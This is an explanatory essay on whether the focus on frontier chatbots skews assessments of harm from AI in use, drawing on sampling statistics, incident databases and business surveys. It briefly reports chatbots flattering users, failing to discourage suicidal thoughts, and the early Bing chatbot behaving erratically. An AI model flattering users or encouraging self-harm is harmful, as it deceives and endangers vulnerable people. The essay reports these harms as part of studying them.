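# Does attention to frontier chatbots distort the assessment of risk from AI in use?

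## The claim and what would test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) includes both chatbots that anyone can open on a phone and scoring programs that hospitals, insurers, employers and welfare offices use out of public view. Some researchers argue that safety research, incident records and new laws focus on a few famous chatbots and the models behind them, and that governments and the public therefore misjudge how much harm AI does in everyday use. Others reply that these models deserve the extra attention because their abilities change fastest and scientists understand their risks least. The dispute is partly factual, about which systems are in use and how often they do harm, and partly about what safety work is for.

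ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has more than 1 billion weekly users, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Its failures can surface quickly because users see them directly. A user can post a bad answer, a reporter can try the same question, and a researcher with an ordinary account can run a thousand variations. Users saw Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behave erratically in long conversations that its developers had evidently not expected anyone to hold.

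Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, MIDAS, had no such audience. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with this case. MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, including that of Brian Russell, who had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him. A claimant in his position sees an accusation from a public office and may never learn that a program produced it. A single false accusation also looks like a clerk's mistake until someone gathers many of them, usually a lawyer, an auditor or a journalist who had a reason to look.

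### Kinds of system

MIDAS is a narrow system, meaning an AI system built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants or flagging sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. The category is wider than chatbots. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes image generators, models that steer robots, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, in its list of types. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes from month to month.

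"Narrow" describes what a system can do, while "embedded" means that it works inside another product or procedure, often unseen by the people it affects. A system can have either property without the other.

| | People open it directly | It works inside something else |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | ChatGPT in a browser | An OpenAI model behind pesticide advice for farmers |
| Narrow | A chess program | A sepsis alert in hospital software; MIDAS |

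Debates about "chatbots versus hidden algorithms" leave out the top right-hand cell. OpenAI's engineers work with the farm-machinery maker John Deere on personalised recommendations for pesticide use, and OpenAI reports more than two million business customers. If such a recommendation damages a crop, the farmer may well blame John Deere. Tests of the underlying model in a chat window will have covered some of the ways it can fail, but hardly how it handles that farm's data. Attention to general-purpose models therefore differs from attention to chatbots, and a researcher could study chatbots a great deal while neglecting much about general-purpose models.

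The provider of a system is the organisation that builds or supplies it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, is the provider of a widely discussed sepsis predictor, and the hospitals that run it are deployers. OpenAI is both provider and deployer when someone uses ChatGPT, but only the provider when another firm builds a product on its model. The provider usually knows how the system performed in testing, while the deployer usually knows whom it scored and what happened to them afterwards.

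The deployed AI population is every AI system in use at a given time, whoever built it and whether or not the people it affects know about it. Its boundary is unclear because many consequential systems are old and simple. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression, which fits a weighted sum of a few recorded facts to past outcomes. Counting regression as AI makes the population huge and mostly unglamorous, while counting only neural networks excludes many of the systems that critics worry about. Raji and colleagues included any technology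 that was claimed to be AI, machine learning or "data-driven". A broad definition like this suits a question about harm, because losing a benefit hurts a person however simple the program was, but it also makes the population much harder to count.

### How "AI" came to mean the chatbot

In June 2022, Raji and colleagues listed as ordinary examples of AI a tenant-screening tool, a facial recognition match that led to a wrongful arrest, algorithms that assigned hospital beds and software that rated teachers. ChatGPT, OpenAI's first consumer product, appeared that November, and much of the public came to think of AI as a program they could talk to. OpenAI passed 1 billion active users in under four years, CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*.

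In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare debate about "AI" to debate about transport in a world whose only word for it is "vehicle". People there argue over whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that ChatGPT and a bank's loan-scoring software differ in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

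Some experts have also narrowed their use of the term. More than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in May 2026 to discuss priorities for technical safety research. The document that followed, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), uses "AI systems" to mean only general-purpose systems, which excludes self-driving cars. This is clear from its scope note, but someone who reads a sentence from page 30 in a newspaper or a minister's briefing could easily take the term to cover all AI.

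The argument began before the change of vocabulary. Months before ChatGPT's release, Raji and colleagues were already complaining that commentators worried about hypothetical, highly competent machines and overlooked the faulty ones in use.

### Three claims and their tests

The complaint about concentration bundles together three claims, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

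The mildest version of the claim is that researchers, record-keepers and legislators give a few general-purpose models a larger share of attention than those models' share of AI in use. Testing it requires a measure of attention, such as papers, incident reports or legal duties, and a measure of use to compare it with. Use is the harder one to measure, because the result depends on what is counted. Suppose a country has one chatbot with 10 million users and 1,000 scoring systems that each judge 5,000 people, and half of all safety papers there concern the chatbot. If use is counted by systems, the chatbot's share of papers is about 500 times its share of use. If use is counted by people, the chatbot accounts for two thirds of use, which is more than its share of papers. Weighting by consequence would change the result again, because a decision on a disability benefit matters more than a request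 for a recipe.

The claim about attention would gain strong support if general-purpose models received a much larger share of attention than of use, by every reasonable measure of use, and it would fail if the two shares roughly matched. It would also weaken if specialists were already studying narrow systems without calling the work "AI safety". A statistician who validates a sepsis score for a medical journal, or an official at the US Food and Drug Administration who reviews a diagnostic device, may never use that phrase.

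The next claim is that unequal attention makes estimates of risk wrong. This happens only if someone draws a conclusion about all deployed AI from evidence about the famous systems, and the neglected systems differ from the famous ones in harm per unit of use. Otherwise the estimates can still be right, just as a geologist who drills only where oil is likely can still describe that field correctly. The estimates could be too low or too high. Neglected systems may be worse because nobody outside checks them, or safer because they are simple and regulators have had decades to get used to them.

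The best test is to compare headlines and voluntary reports with data from settings where somebody counts every case or examines systems regardless of their fame. A large gap would support the claim. Similar harm rates in both sources would count against it, as would evidence that people who estimate risk already correct for what they cannot see. Omitting hospital systems is not an error in an estimate explicitly limited to general-purpose models.

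The last claim, that effort should move, is about where additional work and funding should go. It could be false even if the other two claims are true. Narrow systems might do more harm than anyone supposed, but the remedy might be a procurement rule that needs no further research. Or general-purpose models might do less harm today but be capable of far more in a single event, which is a separate argument with its own evidence. The reverse is also possible. Attention might match use exactly, yet moving some of it might still be worthwhile if cheap checks on benefit systems prevented a lot of misery.

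Testing this claim would require evidence of what extra effort achieves in each area, such as whether deployers repair or withdraw a system after an audit, and whether methods that researchers develop on frontier models also work in the embedded products that run on them. Proof that attention is lopsided will not settle the matter, and neither will a list of terrible cases from either side.

### Who argues what

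Narayanan and Kapoor press the claim about effort hardest, but their version is easy to misread. They hold that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly from deployment, and in a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they conclude that "our efforts should focus more on the deployment stage". By deployment they mean putting a model to use, as opposed to building it. A large part of humanity already uses ChatGPT, and the restatement mentions AI companions and the harmful effects of flattering chatbots among the developments that surprised most observers. One could therefore accept their whole argument and still study chatbots full time.

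*AI Snake Oil* distinguishes generative AI, which produces text and images, from predictive AI, which forecasts what will become of a person. It argues that generative AI has made real progress, while predictive AI "often does not work at all". In one example, an insurer relied on a predicted stay of 17 days for an 85-year-old American. When the 17 days were up, the insurer stopped paying, although she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. According to the book, time is unlikely to fix such systems because many of their flaws are inherent.

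Raji and colleagues are more relevant to the claim about estimates. They describe a "functionality assumption", in which scholars, journalists and policymakers debate whether a system is fair, explainable or dangerously powerful but take for granted that it works. Those debates therefore leave out the harm from plain malfunction. Their criticism extended beyond frontier AI to much of the research on algorithmic fairness. Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of an autonomous agent extremely premature. They made that judgement in 2022, when models were much weaker, but the point about malfunction does not depend on it.

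The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, has a different objection, which is less about how much attention general-purpose models get than about who assesses them and by what standard. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, its co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes a push "to integrate AI everywhere" that calls for another way of accounting for harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of replacing the methods of safety engineering with looser ones under the same names. Their model of good practice is the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr's limit applies to a technology in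 operation, and society can argue about it. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI in military and other critical systems, including general-purpose models, to meet thresholds of that kind.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a series that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, takes the other side. Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 edition to the "emerging risks" of general-purpose AI, defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They give several reasons for this scope. The Bletchley declaration singled out the frontier as a source of particular safety risks. Policymakers also face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. This dilemma is sharpest where scientific understanding is thinnest. Other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, can take up the broader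 effects.

The scope has narrowed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which are outside the focus of the 2026 edition, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributed its omissions partly to a short deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gave the speed of progress and the lack of study as reasons for its own, and acknowledged that narrow AI "can also be highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective".

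These are reasons to study what nobody yet understands and to leave other work to other people, which is adequate only if someone does that work. Someone can accept them without believing that general-purpose models cause most of the harm from AI today. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that, in one respect, frontier models are the more neglected technology. They lack settled rules because most existing standards for managing AI risk predate them and address narrow systems.

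The camps overlap more than their rhetoric suggests. Kapoor belongs to the writing group of the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan is one of its senior advisers. The writing group also includes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose position falls between the two camps. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that safety work should keep unlikely catastrophes in view but put measurable present-day failures first. Her complaint is about the story of human extinction, which is narrower than attention to frontier models. She answers the objection that this story usefully focuses attention and funding by arguing that focus does damage once it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. Researchers could use funding records to check for crowding out. Her case is strong if support for work on narrow systems shrank as frontier research grew. But the two kinds of work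 may scarcely compete if the new money came from donors and companies that would never have paid for an audit of a benefits office.

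## How a biased sample misleads about risk

Nobody can examine every AI system in use, so any estimate of the risk from deployed AI has to rely on a sample. Survey statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1930s. Their methods show how a biased sample can produce either a badly wrong estimate or a good one.

A survey begins with a sampling frame, the list from which the statistician draws cases. Montaquila and Kalton's *Sampling from Finite Populations* describes an ideal frame as one that lists every member of the population once and contains nothing else. Real frames fall short of this. A telephone directory, for example, omits adults with no listed number, lists others twice, and still includes some who have died. Statisticians call these mismatches coverage error, and Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* warns that they bias estimates as well as making them less precise.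 Omissions matter most here, because an AI system missing from the frame can't enter even a very large sample.

Researchers who study AI failures through news reports draw their sample from the failures that journalists heard about. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which checks AI incidents against companies' disclosures to investors, lists among its limitations that databases relying on the press miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking firms.

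Cases on the frame can still differ in their inclusion probability, the chance that a given case ends up in the sample. A statistician who knows these probabilities can correct for the differences with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, published in 1952, which weights each sampled case by one divided by its inclusion probability. A case with inclusion probability π has weight w if it is sampled and zero if it is not, so its average weight over many repeated samples is π × w. For the case to count exactly once on average, π × w must equal 1, so w = 1/π. For example, a case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection gets a weight of 50, so it represents itself and 49 others.

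De Waal and Scholtus (2023), in *Survey Sampling During the Last 50 Years*, state that the insight holds only if each case's probability of being included in the sample is known and greater than zero. Both conditions are hard to meet for AI incidents.

### What a count of incidents measures

The number of incidents of some type in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

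Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as conversations held or patients scored. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the recording probability is the chance that a harm enters the database. Harms can go unrecorded at several stages, from detection to publication. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) both warn that raw counts do not separate these factors. The two teams share several members, so their agreement is not independent, but the point is arithmetic and hard to dispute.

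Harms plausibly differ a great deal in how likely they are to be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues describe one that is likely to enter a database, in which an American chatbot gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. They also imagine one that is very unlikely to be recorded, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

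The following example uses invented figures throughout.

| | Chatbots | Embedded scoring systems |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure in a year | 10 billion conversations | 40 million decisions |
| Harm rate | 1 per million | 1 per thousand |
| Harms | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Recording probability | 1% | 0.05% |
| Records | 100 | 20 |
| Weight of each record | 100 | 2,000 |
| Weighted estimate of harms | 10,000 | 40,000 |

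Chatbots account for 100 of the 120 records (83%) but only 20% of the harms. Someone who assumes the database is representative will conclude that chatbots do five times as much harm as scoring systems, when they actually do a quarter as much. This twentyfold error comes entirely from the twentyfold difference in recording probability. An analyst who knows both probabilities can correct it with the Horvitz-Thompson weights in the last two rows.

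Chance alone will still typically change a count of 20 by four or five from year to year. Each record represents 2,000 harms, so the estimate of 40,000 could easily be off by 9,000. More years of data would reduce that error.

The identity also leaves out severity, since it counts every harm equally. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure turns into harm, times the average severity of that harm. Its main case is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. A database would record that loss as one incident, just as *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record regardless of how many victims it had. To get from harms to risk, an analyst would also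 have to estimate severity, because the weights don't account for it.

### When the recording rate is uncertain

The invented analyst knew the recording probabilities exactly, but no real analyst does. Suppose the probability is still 1% for chatbots, but the analyst knows only that it is between 0.02% and 0.5% for scoring systems. If it is 0.02%, the 20 records imply 100,000 harms from scoring systems, and chatbots cause 9% of the total. If it is 0.5%, they imply 4,000 harms, and chatbots cause 71%, so the records are compatible with any share between 9% and 71%.

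Collecting ten times as many records of each type, over a longer period, would still leave a range of 9% to 71%. Economists call this a problem of identification, which persists even in an infinite sample, unlike statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions rule out some of its logically possible values but leave more than one. He began the formal study of such sets of values in 1989, and the resulting intervals are often called Manski bounds.

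Some estimates from the early months of COVID-19 had very wide ranges. Health authorities knew how many tested people had the virus but could only guess about everyone else. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) combined the test results with weak assumptions about infection among the untested, and put the share of people in Illinois who had caught the virus by 6 April 2020 at between 0.1% and 51.7%. A wide range can still rule things out. In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died, but the same method put the death rate among all infected people at 8.6% at most. In the invented example, the range of 9% to 71% is also very wide, but it excludes the 83% that a reader would take straight from the database.

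Defending the 83% requires assuming that harms from both kinds of system are equally likely to be recorded. Statisticians call the general form of this assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible for data that don't come from an experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" states that a conclusion becomes less believable as its assumptions become stronger.

The statistician William Cochran tried bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but gave them up because they were so wide, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Extra assumptions can narrow bounds, though sometimes only a little. In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) sought to estimate the average mathematics score that Chile's indigenous Aymara students would have achieved if all of them had taken the university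 entrance test. The 847 who took it averaged 502 points. If some students were up to nine times as likely as others to take the test, the average for all of them could lie anywhere from 410 to 591. Assuming that scores are spread symmetrically around the average narrowed this range to between 426 and 578. The researchers add that plausible assumptions are harder to find when the outcome is a yes or no, as it is when the question is whether a system harmed someone.

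Bounds are better used to work out which fact would settle an argument. In the invented example, scoring systems do more harm than chatbots if their recording probability is below 0.2%, and less if it is above. A researcher who only wants to know which does more harm therefore doesn't need the exact figure. They could follow up about 2,000 known victims of scoring errors and count how many of their cases reached a database. If none did, that would be fairly strong evidence that scoring systems do more harm, because the chance of finding no cases would be at most 2% if the recording probability were 0.2% or higher.

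### Harms that never enter the record

Weighting fails completely when the recording probability is zero. The weight, one divided by that probability, is undefined, and the identity gives zero records whether the system harmed nobody or a million people. Montaquila and Kalton say that correcting for members missing from the frame requires information about the population from an outside source. Without it, an analyst can conclude only that a system that scores 40 million people a year harms between zero and 40 million of them.

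Comparing several lists helps to estimate the number of harms that are hard to find. If one organisation lists 100 fatal accidents at sea, another lists 80, and 40 accidents are on both lists, then the larger list contains half of the accidents on the smaller one. It therefore probably contains about half of all accidents, which puts the total near 200. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them reported. The simple calculation assumes that the lists find cases independently and that every case had some chance of appearing on each. Two AI databases that both draw on newspapers don't find cases independently, and harms that newspapers never cover may have no chance of appearing in either, so the calculation would give a total that is too low.

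Incident reports may well miss some harms from embedded AI systems, because people who never learn that a program judged them cannot report an AI incident. An examiner could find such harms by picking systems from a purchasing register and checking their decisions, because the register lists systems whether or not anyone has reported harm from them.

### When unequal attention is good design

None of this means that researchers should study systems in proportion to their numbers. When Jerzy Neyman published the founding paper of modern survey sampling in 1934, the popular method was to build a sample as a miniature of the population, as de Waal and Scholtus recall. The complaint that safety research does not look like AI in use appeals to much the same picture. Neyman instead divided the population into groups, sampled at random within each, and worked out how to share a fixed amount of effort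 among the groups so that the overall estimate would be as precise as possible:

effort for a group ∝ number of members × spread within the group

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far members typically differ from the group's average. An examiner can learn about a whole group from a few members if they are nearly identical, but needs to examine many more if they vary widely.

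Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country has 100 general-purpose models and 10,000 narrow systems. The number of harms a system causes in a year has a spread of 50 among the general models and 0.2 among the narrow systems. Multiplying the number of systems by the spread gives 5,000 for the general models and 2,000 for the narrow systems, so about 71% of the effort should go to the general models, which make up 1% of systems. An inspectorate that has capacity for 70 examinations would carry out 50 on general models and 20 on narrow systems, and its estimate of total harm would typically be off by about 670. If it instead divided the examinations in proportion to the number of systems, it would examine only one general model, and its typical error would be nearly 5,000.

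An analyst needs to weight the results from such a sample. Each of the 50 general models represents two, and each of the 20 narrow systems represents 500. If general models cause an average of 40 harms a year and narrow systems 0.3, the weighted average gives the correct figure of about 0.7 harms per system. Averaging the 70 results without weights would give 29, about 40 times too high. The estimate is biased when an analyst treats the systems that received attention as typical of those that did not. Statistical offices also oversample large businesses, sometimes including every one of the largest, but they don't treat those businesses as typical.

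This is a respectable defence of concentrating on frontier models, but it requires knowing how many systems are in each group and how much their harms vary, which hardly anyone does. Examiners must also choose narrow systems at random from all of them, whereas in practice outsiders tend to learn about the ones that end in a lawsuit or a leak. The method also aims only to estimate the total harm precisely, not to show where effort would prevent the most harm.

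Cost further complicates the defence, because the best number of examinations for each group is proportional to its number of members multiplied by their spread, divided by the square root of the price per examination. If examining a narrow system costs 25 times as much as examining a general model, because it requires access to a hospital's or a benefits office's data, general models should receive 93% of the examinations but only a third of the money. Whether attention looks lopsided would then depend on whether one counted papers or spending.

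The weakest part of the defence is its figure for spread. In experiments, that figure usually comes from a small pilot study. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that splitting an experiment according to a small pilot can give worse estimates than dividing participants equally between treatment and control. With a pilot of 20 people and bell-shaped outcomes, the equal split gives better estimates whenever the two groups' true spreads are within a factor of about 1.4 of each other. In the inspectorate example the spreads differ by a factor of 250, so ordinary noise of this kind would not overturn the result. But Cai and Rafi also find that the method performs poorly when a few outcomes are extreme, and harm from AI may well follow that pattern.

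Suppose that one of the 10,000 narrow systems harms 20,000 people in a year, about the number of cases that Michigan's MIDAS falsely flagged as fraud. This raises the true spread of the narrow group from 0.2 to 200, and more than 99% of the effort should then go to narrow systems. But a random pilot of 100 narrow systems would miss the harmful one 99 times out of 100 and give an estimated spread of about 0.2. According to *When and How to Pilot* (2026), the damage from piloting arises when the designer trusts a spread that came out small by chance, as it would here.

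A biased pilot sample is worse than a small one, because enlarging it does not remove the bias. If the narrow systems with good records are mainly those that passed a regulator's review, they will resemble one another, and narrow systems as a group will look more uniform than they are. Researchers will then examine few of them and are unlikely to discover the mistake. People who worry about frontier models can make the same argument about those models, since every estimate of spread also omits catastrophes that have not happened yet.

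### Totals, rankings and trends

A biased record can mislead about the total amount of harm, which type of AI causes more of it, and whether it is growing. A record can have one of these errors without the others.

In the chatbot and scoring system example, suppose chatbot harms double to 20,000 the following year and scoring harms rise by half to 60,000. If the recording probabilities stay at 1% and 0.05%, the database gains 200 chatbot records and 30 scoring records. Those 230 records vastly understate the 80,000 harms, and they still rank chatbots above scoring systems, which cause three times as many harms. But they give the correct growth rates, 100% for chatbots and 50% for scoring systems, because a recording probability that is the same in both years cancels out when one year's count is divided by the previous year's. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare periods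 instead of estimating absolute levels.

A constant reporting rate cancels out of a trend only within a single type. In the example, total records rise by 92%, from 120 to 230, while total harm rises by 60%, because the faster-growing type is also better recorded. A headline about "AI incidents" as a whole can therefore misstate the trend in harm even if reporting hasn't changed.

A biased sample can also distort trends in percentages. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey that recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. The survey overstated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccination by only a few percentage points in January 2021 but by 17 points in May, so it also overstated the rise in vaccination. At one stage it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people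 would have been, while a well-designed panel of about 1,000 was far more accurate. The Facebook survey's ranking of states barely agreed with official figures in March, but agreed much better by May.

The error could have grown in this way even if the survey was not getting worse at recruiting people. Suppose that vaccinated people are always twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people. When 1% of the population is vaccinated, the survey's estimate is 2%, and when 50% is vaccinated, the estimate is 67%. The error grows from one percentage point to 17 even though the bias stays the same. A reply to the study, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem but objects that no single measure of bias can show whether a survey is fit for tracking change.

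The chance that an incident has been recorded also changes over time, because public interest in a subject rises and falls and reports arrive late. In the sample of self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average delay was 170 days, so the most recent months in such data will tend to look safer than they were.

A count of reported incidents can be a poor measure of risk, as an example from Mengesha and colleagues shows. They studied conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and classed a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million over the same period,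 and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million, by extending OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots.

These numbers are rough, and half of the 12 entries describe safety tests or general patterns instead of individual cases. But if we take the numbers at face value, we can fill in the identity. Exposure tripled and the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, so a sixfold rise in entries implies that the recording probability rose by a factor of about 3.6. The estimated danger of each conversation fell by almost half, but someone who looked only at the database count would think these conversations were becoming much more dangerous.

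## What surveys and inventories show about AI in use

To turn a count of incidents into a harm rate, you need to know how much AI is in use, and nobody measures the whole deployed AI population. Statistical offices count firms, labour economists count workers, financial regulators and governments count "use cases", and AI companies count users. The results differ on how common AI is and on whether general-purpose models or narrow systems make up most of the AI in use.

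### Firms, workers and spending

Estimates of AI use among American businesses depend on the unit counted. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have recently used AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers by counting every firm equally and then by weighting each firm by its number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, also cites a survey that puts the question to individuals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia about their firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) counts businesses that paid for an AI product or service.

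| What is counted | Share using AI | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Bonney and colleagues |
| US firms, weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | About 41% | November 2025 | Allen |
| Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% | Published in early 2026 | Yotzov and colleagues |
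| Businesses paying for AI | More than half | September 2026 | St. Louis Fed |

Weighting by employees nearly doubles the Census figure because large firms use AI more than small ones. In the results that the Census Bureau released on 22 October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 (charted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

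Surveys of workers give higher figures partly because some employees use AI that their employer never formally adopted. In the Census survey, 23% of firms had workers who used AI for their tasks, five percentage points more than the share that reported using it in a business function.

The spending figure is harder to reconcile with the others. At almost the same time, the Census survey found that 24.6% of firms used AI, less than half the share in the spending data. Few firms would pay for AI and then not use it for two weeks, so the two sources probably cover different sets of businesses.

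All these figures record only whether AI is used. Of the firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, and the executives in the four-country survey personally used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, points out that a firm counts as one AI user whether it has bought an assistant for drafting emails or rebuilt its core production process around its own system. This is a serious weakness for assessing risk, because a firm that uses AI to reject job applicants is counted the same way as one that uses it to write adverts.

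### How the question changes the answer

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", including marketing, administration and finance. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Alexander Bick and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) puts the share of firms using AI at about 7% in early 2025, under the old wording, and 17% just after the change.

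The new wording accounts for about seven points of the difference between the two figures. The old question was already producing a figure of about 10% by late 2025, so the other three points came earlier, as more firms took up AI. Castellacci presents the two figures as the results of the two questions, which could suggest that wording explains the whole difference.

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks a broader question. It shows firms with ten or more staff a list of eight AI technologies and asks whether they use any of them for any purpose. In 2025, 20.0% did. Bick and colleagues found that in Europe, use for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production. They applied the European pattern to the American 7% and estimated that 34% of US firms would say yes to a European-style question. Euronews (2026) then reported that American companies were ahead, with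 an estimated 34% against the EU's 20%.

The 34% figure is a projection, and the reworded American survey found half as many users. That result would put the US slightly behind the EU. Bick and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say the same method would have predicted 45.4% for October 2025. They suggest that firms shown a list of eight technologies remember uses they would miss if asked a single general question. If so, the American figure is too low by an unknown amount, and these surveys can't show whether the US or the EU uses more AI.

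Non-response also makes the 18% figure uncertain. The Census Bureau's sample contains about 1.2 million businesses, and about 117,000 of them, or around 10%, answered the detailed questions behind that figure. Without assumptions about the other 90%, one can conclude only that between 2% and 92% of the sample uses AI. The 18% estimate assumes that firms that ignored the survey are much like similar firms that answered. That may well be roughly true, but whether a firm answers could be related to whether it uses AI. For example, a business that has just automated its paperwork may be more likely to respond than one that is too busy to fill in a form.

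Survey trends are more reliable than levels as long as the question wording and the kind of firm that responds stay the same. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports AI use among firms of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that use had reached 24.6% by early October. Firms' own forecasts in the spring had implied a slower rise, to about 22% by the autumn.

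Neither survey separates narrow systems from general-purpose models. Eurostat comes closest because it asks about technologies, but its categories describe tasks. It found that 11.8% of firms used AI to analyse text, 9.5% to generate images, video or audio, and 8.8% to generate language. A firm that analyses customers' complaints would count under text analysis whether it used ChatGPT or a program from 2005 that sorts them using keywords and simple statistics.

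The surveys suggest that most AI in ordinary businesses is used for office work. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that use AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Workers who use generative AI mainly use it to write or edit, look things up and analyse documents. Mistakes in this kind of work can be expensive, but they seldom cause someone outside the business to lose their benefits.

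### Use cases in finance

Counting use cases comes closer to showing what AI does. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% two years earlier, and that foundation models accounted for 17% of use cases. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that firms can adapt to many tasks, so the term means much the same as "general-purpose models". The other 83% of use cases relied on other systems, which in a bank or an insurer are usually models built for a particular job.

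Among these surveys, the Bank of England's is the best evidence that narrow systems outnumber general ones, and it covers an industry whose decisions matter a good deal to its customers. But it is two years old, and the Bank itself took the 17% figure for foundation models as a sign of rapid adoption, because they had hardly existed as a commercial product when it ran its previous survey.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* is more recent but uses a different measure, the share of institutions that have at least piloted each use. Software engineering (75%) and customer support (74%) were more widespread than fraud detection (58%) and credit risk modelling (54%). Companies now commonly use general-purpose models for software engineering and customer support, whereas they have traditionally used narrow systems for fraud detection and credit scoring.

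The two surveys are compatible because they count different things. A bank with one coding assistant and 30 scoring models counts once under each kind of use in the Cambridge figures, but a count of use cases includes one assistant and 30 scoring models. Neither count reflects how many decisions each system makes. A credit model that assesses every applicant and one used for a few hundred business loans a year each count as one use case.

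### The US federal inventory

The US federal government publishes an itemized inventory of its AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires most agencies to update every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. OMB tells agencies to include AI embedded in other software and AI from outside suppliers. Because entries don't depend on reports of harm, the inventory is a much better sampling frame than a collection of news stories.

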